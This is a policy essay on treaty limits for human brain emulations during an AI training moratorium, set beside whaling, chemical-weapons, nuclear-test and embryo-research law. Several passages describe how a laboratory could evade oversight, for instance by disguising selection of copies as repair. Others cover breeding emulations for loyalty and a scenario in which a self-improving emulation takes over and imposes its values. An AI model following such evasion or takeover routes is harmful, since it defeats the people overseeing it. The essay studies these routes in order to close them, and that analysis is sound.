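Without an exclusion for memory, an emulation would break the law just by continuing to run. Emulating a human brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, assuming 1–10 million for each neuron and its synapses. If every operation of a learning emulation counted as training, it would pass the MIRI draft agreement's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in between two weeks and four and a half months. At Carlsmith's lower estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, it would take about 32 years.

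A treaty could exclude ordinary memory in words like these:

> A change to a human emulation's connections is not training if the emulation's own learning rule, copied from the brain, makes the change in response to what the emulation senses, thinks or does. This exclusion does not apply if anyone decides which versions of the emulation to copy, continue, restore or delete by comparing their performance on a task.

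The requirement that the learning rule come from the brain prevents a laboratory from substituting backpropagation and calling it memory. A subtler workaround would be a program that stimulated the emulation's dopamine neurons whenever the emulation solved a programming problem, using the brain's own learning rule in place of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Because the exclusion refers to the senses, it would cover praise from a teacher but not this direct stimulation.

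The second sentence concerns selection, because a laboratory that runs a thousand copies and keeps only the best is searching, even if each copy learns in an ordinary human way. "Anyone" includes a computer program and the emulation itself. A laboratory could still restore the latest working backup after a hardware failure, since that doesn't require comparing scores.

Comparing versions by how closely they match the original brain doesn't select for ability. A laboratory would probably build several candidate emulations of the same person and keep the most faithful, much as fly researchers prefer the versions of a model that agree with recordings. This is a form of model fitting, so it would need a permit. It may also wrong the rejected versions. Carboncopies lists the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the key issues for the field.

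### The case for strict limits

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), a short theoretical paper, contains the most detailed argument about selection. An employer could regularly save an emulation's state, find the moment when it worked best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task, deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take under an hour.

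Larger gains might come from education. An experimenter could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, build the next "generation" from the best and delete the rest. The experimenter could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on being able to delete the failures.

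A simple model gives a sense of how powerful selection could be. Suppose *n* copies learn the same subject in different ways and their test scores vary with standard deviation σ. If a share *r* of the differences reflects real skill, copying the top scorer raises the next generation's skill by about

*r* × σ × *E*(*n*),

where *E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random scores typically lies above the mean. This comes on top of what the average copy learns. The table assumes that *r* is one half and that σ is a tenth of the ordinary variation between people. Both figures are guesses.

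| Copies compared | *E*(*n*) | Gain after ten generations, in standard deviations of ordinary human variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.4 |

Selecting among ten copies achieves nearly half as much as selecting among a thousand. A rule that allowed selection among small numbers of copies would therefore lose much of the benefit of prohibiting it. It would also miss the cases most likely to come first, which would involve few copies because one human emulation would need about 20,000 GPUs. Speed also matters, because if each generation studied for a year, ten generations would take ten years at natural speed but just over five weeks at a hundred times that speed. The model assumes that copies keep varying as much as they did at the start, which they probably wouldn't.

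Selection could change what emulations want as well as what they can do. Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members willingly accept deletion for the group's aims. He gives the example of a war in which retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism that could quickly replace its members might not. This attitude could spread without anyone editing it into a copy, because lineages that objected to deletion would lose business to those that accepted it.

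Direct edits carry a similar risk, because each one makes the emulation less of a copy of a human. For example, an engineer might want to remove an emulated researcher's need for company so that it never gets lonely and works more productively. Byrnes connects that need, one of our inborn drives, with compassion, so removing it could also make the emulation less humane. Nobody knows how likely this is, though people who take medicines that affect mood usually keep their values.

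Shulman also cites Nick Bostrom's scenario in which an emulation makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to find further improvements, and eventually imposes objectionable values on everyone else. Yet Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes "emulation modulation", or adjusting an emulation's motives, among the ways to give a machine acceptable values. *Superintelligence 22*, a reading-group guide to the book, covers this method alongside designing institutions. The tools for adjusting motives could make an emulation kinder or more obedient, so the argument for editing depends on who controls them.

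Shulman suggests that careful selection, testing and cultivation of the earliest emulations might give later ones more human values, and he does not conclude that selection should stop. Teams of copies with known, stable motives could enforce treaties, because operators could return them to a saved state before their loyalties changed. A ban on selecting for performance would still allow an agency to reject an emulation that seemed dangerous. But the ban should also prohibit breeding emulations for loyalty, because a government could use the same method to staff a permanent dictatorship, a danger Shulman raises.

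His prediction of superorganisms also depends on wages falling to the cost of hardware because of an open market or competition between countries, so it is less persuasive for a few emulations in one monitored facility.

### The rights of an emulated person

An emulation might be a person, and limits on changing it would then restrict that person's life. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Applied to a human emulation, this advice would make it hard to justify preventing an emulated person from learning, or leaving their seizures untreated because a correction might count as training.

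Bradley and Saad say it would be reasonable to think a human emulation is at least 50 percent likely to be conscious and have moral interests. They argue that even a 1 percent probability would be enough to require a justification for treatment that would seriously wrong a human. In their main example, set during an AI pause, governments ban systems more advanced than a fictional GPT-7. A company makes a human emulation, Emma, who is legal because she doesn't exceed that level on the relevant benchmarks. The company then adjusts Emma by trial and error, erases her memories when she makes undesirable choices, returns her to more productive states, and creates short-lived copies of her to solve parts of problems.

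Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs, including destroying copies, brainwashing, and "stunting", which includes limiting Emma's ability to improve herself. A moratorium that allowed the company's methods would permit destroying copies and brainwashing, while one that prohibited all self-improvement would require stunting. But Bradley and Saad also think it would be unsafe to let Emma increase her abilities without limit. They propose delaying the creation of such beings until the ethical problems are resolved, which supports a strict moratorium on human emulation more than a permissive exemption.

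Many rights would restrict outsiders more than they would free the emulation. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes a right not to have one's code altered against one's will, which is consistent with a strict limit on editing. It also proposes rights to copy oneself and to self-determination, which conflict with almost any limit on the number of copies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) warns that mass-produced digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. If each copy had a vote, a person with a large enough computer could make enough copies to win an election alone. A cap on copying is therefore easier to defend than a ban on learning, and it leaves each existing copy free to live its own life.

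Consent doesn't solve the problem of editing. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, imagines an implant that lets one man alter another person's intelligence and moods, or kill them, at the press of a button. Creating someone with such an implant might be acceptable if everyone could be relied on to act justly, but not if people would abuse the power. Chomanski concludes that protecting emulations depends mainly on institutions. Bradley and Saad add that a company can't get valid consent to a process if the process itself produces the consent. A person could agree to an edit before their brain was scanned, but the emulation might later change its mind, and the agency would have to respect that.

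Treatment is the easiest change to allow. An agency could permit repairs that restore a function recorded in the original brain, with the emulation's consent if it can give it. But if the original person had severe depression, successful treatment would make the emulation less like the original, so it would fail a test that required a strict match. The permit should therefore also allow changes towards the range found in healthy people, provided the laboratory judges them by the emulation's health and not by its output.

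Self-improvement is harder, because it is the reason some people, including the essayist who opposes emulation research, want a human emulation. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to leave their biological brains behind, perhaps by scanning a brain into a computer and then enhancing the result. A complete ban on edits would remove most of this benefit but leave the benefits of speed and a limited number of copies, which might be enough for AI safety research if a moratorium had already removed the time pressure.

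A narrower rule could let an emulated person ask for one small edit at a time. The laboratory would keep an unedited copy running for comparison, because an edited mind's approval of its own edit is weak evidence that the edit was good. Even under this rule, a laboratory could slowly search for a more capable mind by keeping the edits that improve performance and reversing the others, so each edit should need its own licence.

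### An emulation with frozen connections

A laboratory could avoid much of the difficulty by preventing any lasting change to the emulation's synapses. The emulation would then not be training, and an inspector could check that its stored values were the same every day. It would still need brief changes in synaptic strength, which fade by themselves.

A frozen emulation could not form lasting memories. The closest human comparison is Henry Molaison, who lost most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in a 1953 operation for epilepsy. He could hold a conversation and remember much of his early life, but he soon forgot people he had just met. Unlike the emulation, he could still get better at some skills with practice.

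An emulation with frozen synapses could still do cumulative work by writing notes for its next session, as some language models do. A laboratory could test a thousand sets of notes, keep the set that produced the best results and repeat the process without changing a synapse. A rule about frozen emulations would have to cover their notes too, although the amount an emulation can read in a session limits how much it can gain from them.

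If the emulation is conscious, freezing it amounts to inflicting permanent amnesia. Each time it was restarted from its original state, it would wake as though the scan had just taken place. Bradley and Saad's objection to stunting applies strongly here. Short frozen sessions would help the agency check whether an emulation matches its original before allowing it to learn, but there is a poor case for keeping a person in that condition indefinitely.

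### Ten copies of an AI researcher

Suppose a laboratory has an approved emulation of a volunteer who studies AI alignment. It makes ten copies, gives each a different course of study for a simulated year, and then tests them all. It pauses the nine with lower scores, makes ten copies of the top scorer, and repeats the process. The laboratory never edits a synapse directly, and every copy learns by the emulated brain's own learning rule.

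Most of the usual tests would not flag this project. The copies came from a scanned brain and still have nearly the same wiring, and the parameter ledger records no fitting to a task score. Some departure from the original recordings would be normal, because a year of study changes anyone. Each round would take at least 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the per-neuron rates above, 27 times the MIRI draft agreement's upper limit, but an exclusion that ignored selection would leave all of it uncounted. The sentence about comparing versions would cover the project, because the laboratory uses examination results to decide which copy to continue.

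Skill at alignment research is difficult to measure, so the test would probably consist largely of mathematics and programming. Those skills are just as useful for making AI more capable, which would weaken any argument by the laboratory that it is improving the alignment research a moratorium is supposed to allow. If the copies worked on prohibited AI methods, the treaty's research restrictions should apply to them as they would to any human researcher.

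The copies might all agree to the arrangement in advance. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, so some volunteers may not regard deletion as death. Their agreement would partly answer the objection made on the copies' behalf, but it would not help people outside the laboratory. After several rounds, the remaining copies would also descend only from those who had accepted the contest and won it.

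The laboratory would also have to decide what to do with the losing copies. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that deleting an emulation is at worst like property damage if other copies exist, but that deleting the last one should count as murder because it destroys a unique store of knowledge and experience. After a year apart, each of the ten has knowledge and experiences that the others lack, so none is a full backup of another. By Aaronson's reasoning, deleting any of them would therefore be more serious than damaging property. The laboratory could store them instead, but in the talk that Gizmodo reports, Sandberg asked whether people would keep an emulation in storage indefinitely.

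The agency should prohibit the contest but let the laboratory get some of the same benefit without replacing the people who know less. The copy that learned most could teach the other nine or write them a textbook. The laboratory could also choose the most able volunteer before scanning anyone, as an employer would.

A dishonest laboratory could disguise selection as repair. It could examine ten copies of an emulation, report faults in the nine that scored lower, and "restore" them from the copy that scored best. To guard against this, the agency could require the laboratory to restore each copy only from that copy's own earlier backups, and to record the reason for every pause, deletion and restoration before anyone sees the examination results.

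## Treaty exemptions that depend on purpose: whaling, chemicals and nuclear explosions

A laboratory that disguises selection as repair is using a permitted purpose to hide a forbidden one. The drafters of treaties on whaling, chemical weapons and nuclear explosions dealt with this problem, with mixed results.

A purpose test permits or forbids an activity according to what it is for. Drafters use one when the same act can serve a permitted or a forbidden end. For example, people can kill a whale for tissue samples or for food, and they can use chlorine to disinfect drinking water or to kill soldiers. Banning the act would also stop its harmless uses, while a list of banned acts would miss any invented later. But nobody can observe a purpose directly, so a purpose test depends on what counts as evidence of purpose and who judges that evidence.

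### Whaling for science

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets any member government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The convention's other limits don't apply to these whales, and the permit holders may sell the meat. The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, has a scientific committee that reviews each proposal but can't block it.

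The clause became much more important after 1982, when the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero. The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

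In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice applied an objective test. It asked whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research, and whether the programme's design and operation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. The court expected Japan, which had granted the permits, to explain why the design and operation were reasonable. Japan had argued at first that judges could ask only whether its decision to grant them was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith.

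The judges declined to define scientific research, rate the importance of Japan's aims or consider the motives of individual officials. A government may hope that a research programme will preserve whaling jobs, provided the research alone would justify the number of whales killed.

### The evidence against Japan's programme

Much of the case concerned the number of whales. Japan's researchers wanted, for example, to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If the share was 90 percent at the start, their calculations gave these yearly samples:

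| Yearly fall to detect | Whales a year, over 6 years | Whales a year, over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

The figures roughly follow the usual rule for detecting a steady trend, in which the yearly sample is proportional to

1 / (*b*² × *T*³),

where *b* is the yearly change and *T* is the number of years. Doubling the period cuts the sample about eightfold, so whoever chooses *b* and *T* has largely chosen the number of whales.

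Australia accepted the calculations, but the court objected that Japan had seldom explained the choices behind them, and those choices kept leading to a figure of about 850 minke whales. Japan used a six-year period for minke whales and a 12-year period for fin and humpback whales, although it justified the larger catch by the need to study competition among all three species. Its own expert called the six-year period "arbitrary". The targets for fin and humpback whales were too small. According to the research plan, detecting one of the changes required at least 131 whales of each species a year, but the target was 50. This supported Australia's claim that Japan had decided on the total first and fitted the science to it.

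The court accepted that researchers can't examine a whale's stomach or other organs without killing it. But when a judge asked what Japan had done to check whether nonlethal methods could replace some of the killing, Japan cited only a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement among scientists and an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme. The paper favoured lethal methods partly because they could recover the cost of the research.

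Practice also differed from the plan. Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season, but averaged about 450 a year and killed only 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan blamed the low catches on a fire, sabotage by activists, and a ship that couldn't haul the larger fin whales aboard. The court found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but noted that Japan had never revised its aims or targets. Japan also said that smaller catches could still give useful results, which made the target of 850 harder to defend.

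JARPA II had no end date and had killed about 3,600 minke whales by the time of the judgment. Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, based on a total of nine whales, and neither concerned the programme's aims. Japan's evidence of cooperation with other Japanese institutions came from the earlier programme.

Taking these facts together, the International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to four that JARPA II involved research in a broad sense, but that the killing was not "for purposes of" research. It ordered Japan to revoke its permits for the programme and grant no more. The court did not forbid other research whaling, but said it expected Japan to consider its reasoning before granting new permits.

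### What Japan did next

Japan officially said it would comply, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014). Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it stopped allowing the court to decide disputes about living marine resources, and that winter it began a new research programme that aimed to catch 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the whaling commission, ended its Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

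The court's test worked well on the evidence, but the judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began. A government that lost such a case over emulation could likewise redesign its programme, avoid the court or leave the treaty. Article VIII also has a basic defect because it lets each government judge its own researchers. The MIRI draft agreement would avoid this by leaving exceptions to an international body.

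### How quantity reveals purpose in the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the drafters chose this approach because most toxic chemicals have legitimate uses and because they wanted to cover chemicals that nobody had developed yet.

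OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives the rule about types and quantities a name, the "Principle of Consistency". The rule lets inspectors use quantity as evidence of purpose. A laboratory that tests gas-mask filters might need a few grams of the nerve agent sarin. If it has 10 kilograms, an inspector can doubt its explanation without knowing what anyone there intends. In terms of probability,

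odds of a weapons purpose after seeing the quantity = odds before × *P*(quantity | weapons) / *P*(quantity | permitted work).

Suppose one such laboratory in a hundred secretly works on weapons. Half of these would hold 10 kilograms, but only one honest laboratory in a thousand would. A weapons laboratory is then 500 times as likely as an honest one to hold that amount, so finding it raises the odds that a laboratory works on weapons from 1:99 to about 5:1. These numbers are invented, but they show why an unusual quantity can be strong evidence.

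The same reasoning barely helps with chlorine, because waterworks and factories legitimately hold tonnes of it. It doesn't help with tear gas either, because police may use the same canister that an army may not use as a weapon of war. In both cases, the clearest evidence of a forbidden purpose comes only when somebody uses the chemical.

The rules are stricter for the most dangerous chemicals, which the convention lists in Schedule 1. According to *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000*, a page from NACWC, India's authority for the convention, a country may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in amounts it can justify, and never more than one tonne in total. A country with 900 kilograms of sarin would still be breaking the rules if it had no good reason for holding it.

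The number of AI chips a project holds can be strong evidence of its purpose, as with sarin, or weak evidence, as with chlorine. A fly model runs on a laptop, so a thousand H100s in a fly laboratory would be strong evidence of another purpose. But a human emulation might legitimately need 20,000 GPUs, which is enough to train a large AI system. Quantity is therefore weakest as evidence for the projects that would worry an agency most.

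### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, reflected this hope by promising countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost. Article II still barred those countries from making or acquiring any nuclear explosive device, even for peaceful use. The nuclear powers would carry out the explosions for them and keep control of the devices.

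India never joined the treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had maintained that a peaceful explosion was a peaceful use. Canada rejected this and ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed a group to tighten their controls. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

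In a 1976 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to preserve the distinction between peaceful nuclear explosions and weapons tests. The treaty limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the limit they had already agreed for weapons tests, so that neither could test a larger weapon by calling it a peaceful project. But engineers could still learn something about weapons from a peaceful explosion below the limit.

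The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China sought an exception for peaceful explosions until the last months of the negotiations. It settled for a clause that would let a later conference reconsider the matter, but only by consensus and only if an amendment ruled out any military benefit. The treaty has not entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

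Negotiators dropped the exemption mainly because a peaceful device works the same way as a bomb, so exploding one tests the design whatever the purpose. The benefits had also been disappointing. The United States carried out 27 peaceful explosions and the Soviet Union more than a hundred, but the natural gas released by the American explosions was too radioactive to sell, and conventional methods could do most of the digging. By 1996 few governments had any use for the exemption. The precedent shows that honest intentions are little protection when the permitted act itself produces the forbidden knowledge. An exemption for emulation could still be justified, because emulation might offer much larger benefits.

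### Applying the court's questions to an emulation project

Suppose a laboratory has a permit to emulate a million neurons of a mouse's visual cortex in order to study blindness. It plans to fit the model to one hour of recordings. The computation it needs is

operations per second × seconds of recording × 3 × passes through the data × versions trained,

where the 3 allows for backpropagation. At 10 million operations a second for each neuron, 1,000 passes and 10 versions would take about 10²¹ FLOP. The laboratory instead asks for 10,000 passes and 500 versions, which brings the total to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

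As with the whales, nobody disputes the multiplication, but the agency would have to examine why the laboratory chose those numbers. The laboratory could point out that the fly motion study trained 50 versions, but it would still need a reason for training ten times as many. The agency should also look at the project's total compute, because each version takes only about 10²¹ FLOP, and if each counted as a separate training run, none would need a report under the MIRI draft agreement.

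After two years, inspectors find the following:

| Question from the whaling case | What inspectors find |
|---|---|
| Did the project consider less risky methods? | It never tried a smaller model or one with fixed synapses |
| Does the scale fit the aim? | It has given no reason for 500 versions |
| Are its means suited to the aim? | Of 60 staff, 6 study vision and 40 used to train language models |
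| Does practice match the plan? | It has used 4 × 10²³ FLOP but fitted only 20 versions to recordings |
| Is there an end date? | No |
| What has it produced? | Two papers on faster training and none on blindness |
| Does it cooperate with related projects? | It has no contact with eye-disease researchers |

The fourth row is the most serious because twenty versions account for only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 5 percent of the computation, and the laboratory would have to explain the rest. The staff seems poorly matched to the research plan, as was Japan's ship, which couldn't take aboard many of the whales that its plan required. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, since recordings may arrive late and former language-model engineers may be good at fitting brain models. But a laboratory with such problems would normally revise its plan, as the court expected Japan to do.

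The agency could therefore revoke the permit without proving that anyone lied, even if it accepted that the laboratory was doing some real neuroscience. Waiting for a court would take too long, because four years passed between Australia's application and the judgment. The agency should be able to suspend a project as soon as it finds a large mismatch, and the permit should expire unless the laboratory shows that it has met intermediate targets.

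### When the forbidden product is knowledge

The imagined laboratory is easy to catch because its stated aim is false. Another laboratory could openly try to discover how visual cortex learns, hire the right staff, use little computation and report excellent results. It would do well on all of the court's questions, because the court compares a project's methods with its aim and does not assess the aim itself. Yet its discovery might help AI developers more than anything the first laboratory did.

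The agency would therefore need a list of permitted aims, like the one in the chemical convention. Studying blindness could be on the list, while searching for a new learning rule would need separate approval. A company such as Flourish could get a permit for brain mapping even though its investors hope to profit, provided the mapping alone justified the scale of the work. That permit would not cover a search for the brain's core algorithm.

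Quantity limits also aren't useful for emulation research, because an efficient learning rule might fit on one page and a laboratory that has discovered it doesn't need a stockpile. The chemical convention sensibly doesn't count a plant as a weapons factory if it produces a Schedule 1 chemical only as an unavoidable by-product, the chemical makes up no more than 3 percent of total output, and the plant is open to inspection. An emulation project can't meaningfully keep dangerous knowledge below 3 percent of its findings, but it could be required to declare any dangerous discovery as soon as it recognised it.

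Two of the court's questions could mislead the agency. The court counted few publications and little cooperation against Japan, but a responsible emulation laboratory might publish little because it had found something dangerous. The agency would then have to judge confidential results itself, which would be harder than counting papers and would reveal the secret to its reviewers.

A late decision also does more damage in AI research than in whaling or chemicals. Japan's whaling stopped for a season after the judgment, and a government can destroy a stock of sarin, but researchers will still know a training method after they are ordered to stop using it.

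The whaling case suggests where a purpose test could still work. Japan's extra killing was visible because the research needed fewer whales than the programme set out to take. Similarly, diverting a project that maps a brain, or fits a model whose synapses stay fixed, to AI development would usually require extra computation or different data. Research into how a brain learns is closer to the case of nuclear explosions, because even an honest and proportionate experiment could reveal what a moratorium is meant to keep from AI developers. For that research, the agency would have to decide before the experiment whether the knowledge was worth having and who should have access to it.

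## Licensed embryo research and the 14-day rule

In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) already decides whether each research project on human embryos may begin. It can license a project only for purposes that Parliament has listed, and it cannot allow an embryo to develop in a laboratory for more than 14 days, however valuable the research might be.

### How a committee chose 14 days

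The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in 1978. IVF often produces more embryos than a couple needs, and researchers wanted to study the spare ones. The British government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend what the law should allow.

The Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984) considered how people ought to treat embryos. It declined to say when an embryo becomes a person, because it thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. The members agreed that a human embryo deserves some protection in law, and that nobody should experiment on one if animals or another method would serve. Most wanted research to continue under licence, because doctors could not have developed infertility treatments without it. Three of the sixteen members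 opposed all embryo research, and four more opposed creating embryos for it.

The committee then needed a time limit. An embryo begins to attach to the womb about six days after fertilisation and finishes between days 11 and 13. On day 14 or 15, a ridge of cells called the primitive streak appears on the flat disc from which the fetus will grow. Occasionally two streaks form, and this is the last stage at which one embryo can become identical twins. The first sign of a nervous system, a groove in the disc, appears around day 17. Witnesses suggested limits based on several of these events.

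| Proposed limit | Supporters and reasons |
|---|---|
| About day 6 | Some groups, because the embryo begins to implant |
| Days 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council and Royal College of Physicians, because implantation ends |
| Day 14 | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, because neural development begins |
| A few days before day 22 | People who thought that only the capacity for pain mattered, because the neural tube starts to close on day 22 or 23 |

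*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) dates the Warnock committee's choice of the primitive streak to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The committee regarded the streak as the start of an embryo's development as an individual. Most authorities expected it to appear on about day 15, so a 14-day limit left a small margin. According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, a US government report had already suggested a 14-day limit in 1979, though the limit never became American law.

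### Why a partly arbitrary limit can be a good one

The Warnock committee admitted that development is continuous and that there is no single biological point at which research should stop. It still thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, from the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports embryo research, gives Mary Warnock's reasoning that a law has to be certain and that it is easier to count days than to judge how far an embryo has developed. She denied that the number was totally arbitrary.

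The 14-day limit works like a voting age. Nobody becomes fit to vote overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but a birthday is much easier to check than political maturity. With a fixed number of days, a researcher knows in advance what is legal, and an inspector needs only the date of fertilisation. If the law instead let researchers keep an embryo "until it matters morally", each laboratory would set its own limit, and a prosecutor would have to prove a philosophical claim in court. PET's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* compares the prohibition to a brick wall, because a lawyer can answer any question about it with "no".

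Clarity justifies setting a number but not choosing 14, since a limit of 60 days would have been just as clear. The biological evidence narrowed the choice, because day 14 falls after implantation and before any nervous system forms. Between those two points, a day more or less would have made little difference.

People who reject the compromise are unlikely to find this convincing. Some witnesses told the committee that an embryo has the same right to life as a child. If they are right, a clear limit only sets how long the wrong may continue. If only pain matters, the limit stops useful research at least a week too early. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations* notes that the committee considered both individuality and pain, and never claimed that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. This made agreement easier, but it also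 lets anyone who wants a different limit argue that the original was chosen partly for convenience.

### What the law prohibits

Parliament adopted the limit in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. A licence cannot authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and the Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, whether or not anyone has seen it. If a laboratory creates an embryo on 1 March, the last day it can keep the embryo is 14 March, or earlier if the streak appears sooner. Time in a freezer doesn't count, so freezing the embryo for ten days would move the last possible day to 24 March.

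The offences section of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* sets a maximum of ten years in prison for breaking the 14-day limit. The maximum is two years for working without a licence or for knowingly or recklessly giving false information in a licence application. Junior staff have a defence if they had good reason to believe they were working under a valid licence. In England and Wales, prosecutions require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

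### Applying for a licence

HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* lists eight research aims, including finding out why some pregnancies end in miscarriage, treating infertility, developing better contraception and learning about serious disease. A team applying for a licence first discusses its project with HFEA staff and obtains approval from an independent research ethics committee. It also names a "person responsible", who completes a self-assessment on the relevant law and is then accountable for the conduct of the whole laboratory. The application fee is between £500 and £750.

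Peer reviewers then check that the aim is lawful, that the project needs human embryos, and that it needs the number and types requested. The International Court of Justice examined Japan's whale numbers in much the same way, but only after the whaling had begun. If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through its protocols. A Licence Committee, which considers applications every other month, makes the decision. The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months, and a licence lasts at most three years.

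The Warnock committee had recommended most of this procedure, including a separate licence for each project. It also wanted a lay person to chair the regulator, so that scientists would not appear to be supervising themselves. It recommended that the regulator report to Parliament each year on the research under way and the number of embryos used. HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022) require researchers to keep their records intact for a specified period and to explain the nature of the research to donors before they consent.

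The list of aims restricts research less than it seems to. The eighth aim is to increase knowledge about the development of embryos, which covers almost anything an embryologist might want to do. The time limit and the reviewers' questions about necessity impose most of the restriction.

It is hard to know how well the 14-day limit would have stopped a determined researcher. For its first 25 years nobody could have broken it, because embryos in a laboratory died after five or six days, so its long survival is weak evidence that inspection works. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* reports that some speakers in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 complained of inconsistent inspection standards, though the debate was mainly about fertility treatment, not research.

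### When laboratories reached the limit

In 2016 scientists reported that they had kept human embryos alive almost to the legal limit. The 14-day rule, which had not limited researchers before, now stopped experiments they could do. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics told peers before the June debate that laboratories now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die.

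The HFEA recommended a longer limit after a board meeting in November 2024. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said that research beyond 14 days could provide valuable information for purposes already in the law. The proposed limit is 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters usually choose 28 days because, from about that age, scientists can study donated tissue from terminated pregnancies and so have less need for embryos grown in a laboratory.

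That is a different kind of reason from Warnock's. Day 28 comes after the neural tube has begun to close, so the new limit would be later than any dated proposal her committee considered. Its supporters could still argue that an embryo feels nothing at that age, because the committee heard that working nerve activity probably begins much later in pregnancy, but they could not argue, as supporters of the present limit can, that no nervous system has begun to form.

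PET also argues that the present limit discourages research well before day 14, because projects that come close to the limit have more trouble getting permission and funding. The HFEA acknowledges that some opponents of a longer limit accept embryo research but want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before asking for an extension. Others object to embryo research altogether.

The two sides also disagree about public opinion. PET cites a 2017 poll, a 2022 survey carried out for the charity and a 2023 public dialogue, and interprets all three as showing openness to a longer limit. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, says the HFEA ignored overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. Both accounts could be accurate, since people with strong objections are more likely to answer a consultation, while pollsters try to question a representative sample.

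The HFEA can't change the limit itself. At the beginning of December 2026, two years after the recommendation, the limit was still 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics was carrying out a review to inform reform of the law. Its *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* divides the review into four phases: the science, the ethics, a public dialogue and a comparison of policy options.

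### Embryo models and the definition of an embryo

Scientists can also use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble embryos. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* doesn't make clear whether these embryo models count as embryos, because it defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". The definition also covers an egg undergoing any process that could produce an embryo, but a model made from stem cells doesn't begin as an egg.

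Parliament has had this problem before. The original Act described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament passed an emergency law against placing a cloned embryo in a woman, and higher courts later reversed the judge's decision. Parliament added the wording about eggs and other processes when it updated the Act in 2008. The new wording covered cloning, but it became outdated once scientists could make embryo-like structures without an egg.

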